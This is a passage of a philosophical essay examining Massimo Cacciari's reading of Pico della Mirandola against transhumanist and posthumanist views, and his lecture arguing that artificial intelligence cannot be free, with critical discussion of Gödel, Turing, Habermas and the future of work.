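Transhumanists also draw on the speech. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher and prominent defender of human enhancement, counted it among the movement's forerunners in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005). The speech suits their cause because a creature whose maker has left it unfinished seems to have permission to continue the work. In *The decline of man*, the Italian philosopher Roberto Marchesini recalls that the technological enthusiasm of the 1990s revived Pico's idea of human beings as pure possibility, and that people who announce a coming post-human regularly appeal to the early humanists.

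No reviewer reports that Cacciari compares his Pico with the transhumanists', so the contrast has to be inferred from his reading of the *Oration*. Transhumanists regard ageing, illness and weak memory as limits that technology might remove. The restlessness Cacciari describes is not that sort of limit, because someone who lived for 500 years with a perfect memory could still be dissatisfied, and might have more to be dissatisfied about. On this view, longer life and better faculties would change what people can do but would not end their restlessness.

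The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a transhumanist can want a longer life without expecting it to bring contentment. They conflict directly over proposals like that of David Pearce, a British transhumanist who wants to abolish suffering by biological means. Cacciari holds that a satisfied human being would stop inventing things. Pearce expects people to keep striving because some states would still feel better than others, even if none of them hurt. Neither has evidence from a population that has abolished suffering.

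The transhumanist also has a fair reply to Cacciari's reading of Pico, because Pico sets no upper limit to self-shaping. His God makes Adam "neither mortal nor immortal" and leaves the rest to him. Pico urges his audience to despise mediocrity and rival the highest angels, and he says that we shall be second to them in nothing if we will it. Cacciari adds the word "never" in his own account of the ascent. Roveratto reports that even Cacciari's Pico seeks a knowledge that justifies itself by becoming power, in a kind of magic that completes human nature, which seems closer to experimental science than to Alberti's gloomy comedies.

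Pico's ambition still differed from the transhumanists'. He asks his listeners to neglect the goods of the body, and he holds that neither bark nor hide decides what a creature is, so a new body would not raise anyone. He also says that we cannot reach the angelic life by our own efforts and need the guidance of the saints and sages. Above all, he wants the self to disappear into God, whereas people who hope to escape death through technology usually want to remain themselves. Copenhaver does call the angelic life a "post-human peak", but a person who reached it would not survive as a separate self.

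### The posthumanist objection

Posthumanist writers think transhumanists have not left humanism. Leghissa, Molinar Min and Salzani (2017), in *Limiti e confini del Postumano*, define posthumanism by the conviction that the old humanism is over, and complain that transhumanists fail to examine the human-centred story they inherited. Biuso (2018), in *Oltre l'umanismo, oltre l'umanitarismo*, calls one branch of the movement "anthropocentric hyperhumanism".

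Marchesini gives the fullest reasons. He agrees that the appeals to Pico are appropriate, and he objects to them for that reason. People who dream of angels made by technology still imagine man in control, using the rest of the world as his instrument. Marchesini thinks that technology hybridises us, so that the tools and other species we live with change what we are. If technology merely enhanced us, the main question would be how to control our new power, but in his view hybridisation brings risks that better control will not remove.

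Marchesini's criticism also applies to Cacciari, who relies on Pico's denial of a human essence to show that humanism did not worship man. Marchesini considers that denial itself human-centred. He describes the humanists' man as a neutral, protean being who can stand for everything because he is nothing in particular. The *Oration* fits this description well. In it, every other creature has a nature, while Adam has none and holds the seeds of all the others. Animals contribute to him only as names for the ways he can fail.

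Gisondi answers on Cacciari's behalf that the humanists' disenchantment broke with the medieval belief that God had made everything for man. Cacciari's human beings are hardly masters of the universe, but his reading still leaves them as the only exception in nature.

Ficino's thought may be harder for transhumanists to claim than Pico's. Lollini reports that Stéphane Toussaint, a specialist in Florentine Platonism, thinks Ficino's idea of humanity rested on learning, unity and charity and could still serve as a partial antidote to posthuman philosophy. These three terms describe how people should treat one another and do not require man to be the only animal without a nature.

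Marchesini does not reject everything in humanism. He credits the humanists with treating humanity as something that people become, and says they prepared the way for the later criticism of anthropocentrism. He wonders whether his own position might be a new humanism. He settles on "posthumanism" because he thinks humans become what they are through other beings, while Pico's Adam needs only to choose what he will be.

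## Cacciari's lecture on technology and artificial intelligence

Cacciari also thinks that technology changes what human beings are, though he worries about it more than Marchesini does. He explains why in the *Lezione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, published in 2025 in *Astrid Rassegna*, the review of a Roman foundation that studies public institutions.

The text reads like a transcript, but it gives no place or date. Cacciari mentions only the theme of "this year's meetings" and a talk he gave at the same venue some years earlier. Padova Neuroscience Center's *Intelligenza Artificiale (IA), Etica e Cybersecurity* (2024) is a poster for a seminar on 16 January 2024, at which he was to discuss with Maurizio Corbetta and Mauro Conti whether an AI system can be ethical and secure. Nothing links the lecture to that seminar, which was planned as an hour's conversation among the three men and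 seems to have been a different event.

Cacciari wants to discuss how the natural relates to the artificial. He tells his audience that he is not a specialist and leaves the engineering, the economics and the rivalry between great powers to others.

### Technique and the break

Cacciari begins with Aristotle's remark that human beings by nature desire to know. All making comes from that desire, so everything artificial has a root in nature, and he thinks people who present this as news are stating the obvious. In his view, *tecnica*, or technique, his word for planned making guided by theory, is what needs explaining. Other animals adapt to their surroundings and also alter them, which he calls tactics. Human beings have strategies, meaning that they set a goal, work out the means and, if the means do not exist, make them. He grants that a few primates produce tools but says they have no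 plan.

Cacciari's claim that nothing in the animal world resembles technique is too strong. In 2009 the cognitive scientist Mathias Osvath described a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo that calmly gathered stones before opening time and threw them at visitors hours later. Cacciari could accept that the difference between humans and animals here is one of degree, though an enormous one, without losing much of his argument. Marchesini would recognise in his claim the habit of making man the only exception.

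Cacciari then turns to Sophocles' *Antigone*, where the chorus sings that nothing is more *deinon* (both wonderful and terrible) than man. Man crosses the winter sea, wears away the earth with his ploughs, snares birds and fish, and finds a way through everything except death. Cacciari places the song in the play's second choral ode, but it is the first. Alberti's speech on the restless animal contains a similar list of man's activities.

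Cacciari uses the ode to argue that the Greeks already saw technique as a power that tends towards the unconditioned, and feared that it would turn into *hybris*, the arrogance that tramples on everything else. He is responding to the many 20th-century writers who thought that boundless technical ambition was modern. Oswald Spengler called it "Faustian", and Heidegger and what Cacciari calls his "little grandchildren" said much the same.

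Cacciari sees one break with earlier technique. Until recently, technique worked on things outside us, and the German idealists Fichte and Hegel described its aim as turning all of nature into material for the self to use. Now people can alter their own biology and the traits their descendants inherit, so they have become material too. Earlier technique also had a philosophy built into it, since Francis Bacon and Leibniz could say that it made a useful world. Cacciari finds no comparable idea of what should govern a technique that can redesign its users, and he thinks our culture is unprepared for such a technique.

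Heidegger came close to this in *The Question Concerning Technology*, where he warned that man might come to count as mere stock and cited the phrase "human resources" as a sign of it. But he was describing an attitude, whereas Cacciari is describing something laboratories can do. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV.

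### The argument about machine minds

Cacciari treats artificial intelligence as part of the same break, because in it the mind tries to make another mind. His argument has six steps:

1. Nobody knows what natural intelligence is. If it were only calculation, scientists might match it exactly to processes in the brain, but thinking also involves feeling.
2. Machines will acquire more of this too. They will develop on their own, learn our feelings and respond to them, and perhaps learn our anguish. People talking to them will no longer be able to tell whether they are human.
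3. The difference must therefore lie in what each kind of mind is. Intelligence is always directed at some object. In consciousness it turns back on itself and asks "who are you?", and what it finds is its own singularity, the individuality that cannot be reduced to anything else.
4. Knowledge of this singularity is the basis of freedom. To be free is to be oneself and nobody else, although relationships with others make a person more aware of it.
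5. A machine may become conscious, but it would be conscious of being a product. It has identifiable makers, while the chain of causes behind any human being is too complex for anyone to determine.
6. A machine therefore cannot be free, however far it develops by itself.

In the fifth step, Cacciari distinguishes a product with known makers from a human being. He calls this difference logically insurmountable and compares its certainty to that of the principle of non-contradiction.

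For the first step Cacciari relies on Descartes, who counted sensation as a form of thinking. When Cacciari dismisses Cartesian dualism as a textbook legend, he can only mean a split between reason and feeling, because Descartes held that mind and body are distinct substances.

Cacciari illustrates the second step well with an anthill. People see at once that it is not a building, but a visitor from another planet, even a more intelligent one, might have great trouble telling anthills from houses. Jacques Monod opened *Chance and Necessity* (1970) with a similar puzzle, in which a Martian programme looks for regular and repeated shapes and wrongly classes honeycombs as artefacts. Cacciari thinks we make such distinctions by something close to a feeling, which he expects to fail us when we face a machine that talks.

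The second step also creates a problem for the later ones. Among the things machines might learn, Cacciari lists "our being-towards-death", and asks "why not?" The phrase is Heidegger's, and in *Being and Time* facing death makes a person aware of being this individual and no other, because nobody else can die in his place. If a machine could really learn that, it would already know its own singularity. Cacciari can avoid the contradiction by saying that the machine would only imitate our awareness of death. He would then need to explain how we know it is imitating, since by his own account its behaviour will not show it.

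### What Gödel and Turing wrote

Cacciari supports the second step with a "famous debate" between the logician Kurt Gödel and the mathematician Alan Turing. In his version, Gödel was sure that a conversation would soon expose a machine, because a machine has a finite number of states and "my brain" does not. Turing replied that machines would develop until the distinction no longer held.

No such debate took place. The closest thing to it is two criticisms written more than twenty years apart. The conversational test that Cacciari attributes to Gödel is Turing's. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a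 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

In the same paper Turing answered an objection based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent machine for proving theorems of arithmetic will miss some truths. Turing agreed that every particular machine has such limits, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them.

Gödel was more cautious than the objectors. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded from his theorem only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but did not claim to have proved it.

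Around 1972, long after Turing's death, Gödel wrote a note on what he called a philosophical error in Turing's work. Turing had argued in 1936 that a person who is calculating passes through only finitely many states of mind. Gödel objected that the mind is always developing. He thought it might have finitely many states at each stage, but that the number could grow without limit as the mind formed new abstract concepts. According to his friend the logician Hao Wang, Gödel believed that the brain works basically like a digital computer and that the mind is separate from it, so Cacciari attributes nearly the opposite view to him by using the words "my brain".

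These corrections do little harm to the main argument, because Cacciari agrees with Turing about what machines will be able to do and looks elsewhere for what distinguishes humans. AI's successes in mathematics are strong evidence against the view that original mathematics requires a human mind, but they can neither refute nor confirm Cacciari's argument, which sets no limit on what machines can achieve. Proving a given theorem means reaching a fixed goal, and he expects unfree machines to do that extremely well.

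### Whether origin settles freedom

The argument depends mainly on the fifth step, where Cacciari contrasts a machine that is "absolutely determined" with a human being whose causes are "indeterminable". Both descriptions could apply to the same thing, since causes can fix an event completely even if nobody could ever list them. If he means that human beings have no determining causes, he has assumed the freedom he wants to establish. If he means only that their causes are too complicated to trace, he has to show that a machine's causes are simpler.

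That is doubtful for current systems. Engineers choose a neural network's design, data and training goal, but the training process adjusts the billions of numerical settings that produce its answers. Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to obtain.

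Cacciari quotes a saying that if one cell of his body told its life story, it would tell the story of the cosmos, and he adds that this could never be true of an artificial intelligence. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and the causes of that writing are as complex as the causes that produced the people who wrote it.

Cacciari could reply that something can be a product even if its makers don't understand it, since they made it for a purpose. That is true and probably the strongest part of his case. But it is hard to see why having a maker with a purpose should rule out freedom. Pico's God made Adam for a purpose and still left him free. A believer who thinks God created her for a reason also knows herself as a product, and she does not conclude that she is nobody in particular.

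Cacciari himself raises a harder case when he likens the makers of AI to people who edit DNA. If having identifiable designers takes away freedom, the gene-edited twins born in 2018 should be a little less free than other children. Jürgen Habermas, the German social philosopher, raised a similar worry in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He argued that we can see ourselves as authors of our own lives partly because nobody else decided how we began. A child can later argue with her parents about her upbringing, but not with a choice they built into her genes. He accepted genetic intervention to prevent serious disease, because the future person could be expected to agree.

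Unlike Cacciari, Habermas gives a reason why it should matter that somebody planned us. His conclusion is also weaker than Cacciari's. He thought that a designed person might find it harder to regard her life as her own and to stand as an equal with those who designed her, but he did not say that she would be incapable of freedom. She would still know that she was this person and no other, which is all Cacciari's fourth step requires. Once we admit that a partly designed person can be free, the question becomes how much design is too much, and because that is a matter of degree, the answer cannot have the certainty of logic.

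Cacciari might have done better to start from the fact that AI models can be copied. A company can run thousands of identical copies of one model at once, and it is unclear which of them, if any, would be the "I" that knows itself as singular. This objection would concern individuality itself and would not need a theory of origins. It would not prove that every possible machine lacks singularity, though, since engineers could build a machine and never copy it.

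Cacciari observes that in science fiction a machine sometimes frees itself, and says that it then ceases to be an artificial intelligence. This also protects his conclusion that no artificial intelligence can be free, but only by making it true by definition.

### Obedience

Cacciari also asks, more practically, who would spend billions of dollars to produce a free intelligence. In his view, the companies want an intelligence that obeys, is always available and pursues whatever goal it is given without distraction. Human beings, by contrast, have what Hegel called the power of negation, the ability to say no. Cacciari says that this difference cannot be overcome and that nobody intends to overcome it.

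This is largely right about what makers want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how it wants its models to behave, within firm boundaries that the company sets and subject to human oversight. But it treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, rather than as orders to follow to the letter, because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. So OpenAI is trying to build something more like a trusted employee than a tool that does exactly what it is told. A model that refuses a user's request because the company has ruled it out is still obeying the company, though, and Cacciari could fairly say that this is not the freedom he means.

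The practical argument cannot support the logical one. Even if nobody wants to build a free machine, it may still be possible to build one, and a company can build something with properties it did not want.

### The choice about work

The lecture ends with what Cacciari calls the fork of the epoch. He says technique has always brought a way of life with it, so people who build obedient intelligences also spread an idea of what good work is. One possibility is that machines take over all labour that does not express a person's singularity, leaving people to do what they freely choose. He calls this an extraordinary prospect of liberation and sees no logical obstacle to it. He also says any demonisation of technology is ridiculous.

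The other possibility, which he thinks is already coming true, is that the machine becomes the standard for the worker. A small group of "creatives" and their financiers develop the systems. Everyone else has to become as efficient and compliant as the machine, which means getting rid of the unpredictability that comes with being free. Those who fail become superfluous, and society will "assist them somehow". He plays on the Latin *superfluens*, "overflowing", to describe people whom it is convenient to let drain away.

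This account of the pressure on workers has a problem. If machines are best at predictable and obedient work, workers who imitate them make themselves easier to replace. Employers might instead pay for what machines do badly. Cacciari's description fits better where a machine does part of a job and sets the pace for the person doing the rest. But even that kind of pressure is older than AI, since Frederick Taylor was timing factory workers' movements with a stopwatch in the late 19th century.

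Call centre staff, too, were reading from scripts and working to timed targets long before chatbots could do any of their work. Employers evidently wanted predictable and obedient workers before machines became the standard. Cacciari may still be right that AI is making the pressure worse. He thinks the change is obvious and faster than anyone could have imagined a few years ago, but he gives no figures or examples.

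Cacciari says little about how to take the better path. In the lecture he calls for cultural and political understanding and thinks there may still be time to react. He had been more definite at the Filosofarti festival in February 2021. According to MalpensaNews (2021), he said there that science could not end the exploitation of work and that only "extraordinary political action" could. On this view, the outcome depends on who controls the machines and shares in what they produce. He does not address this in his argument about consciousness, and a machine without freedom could be used to bring about either future.
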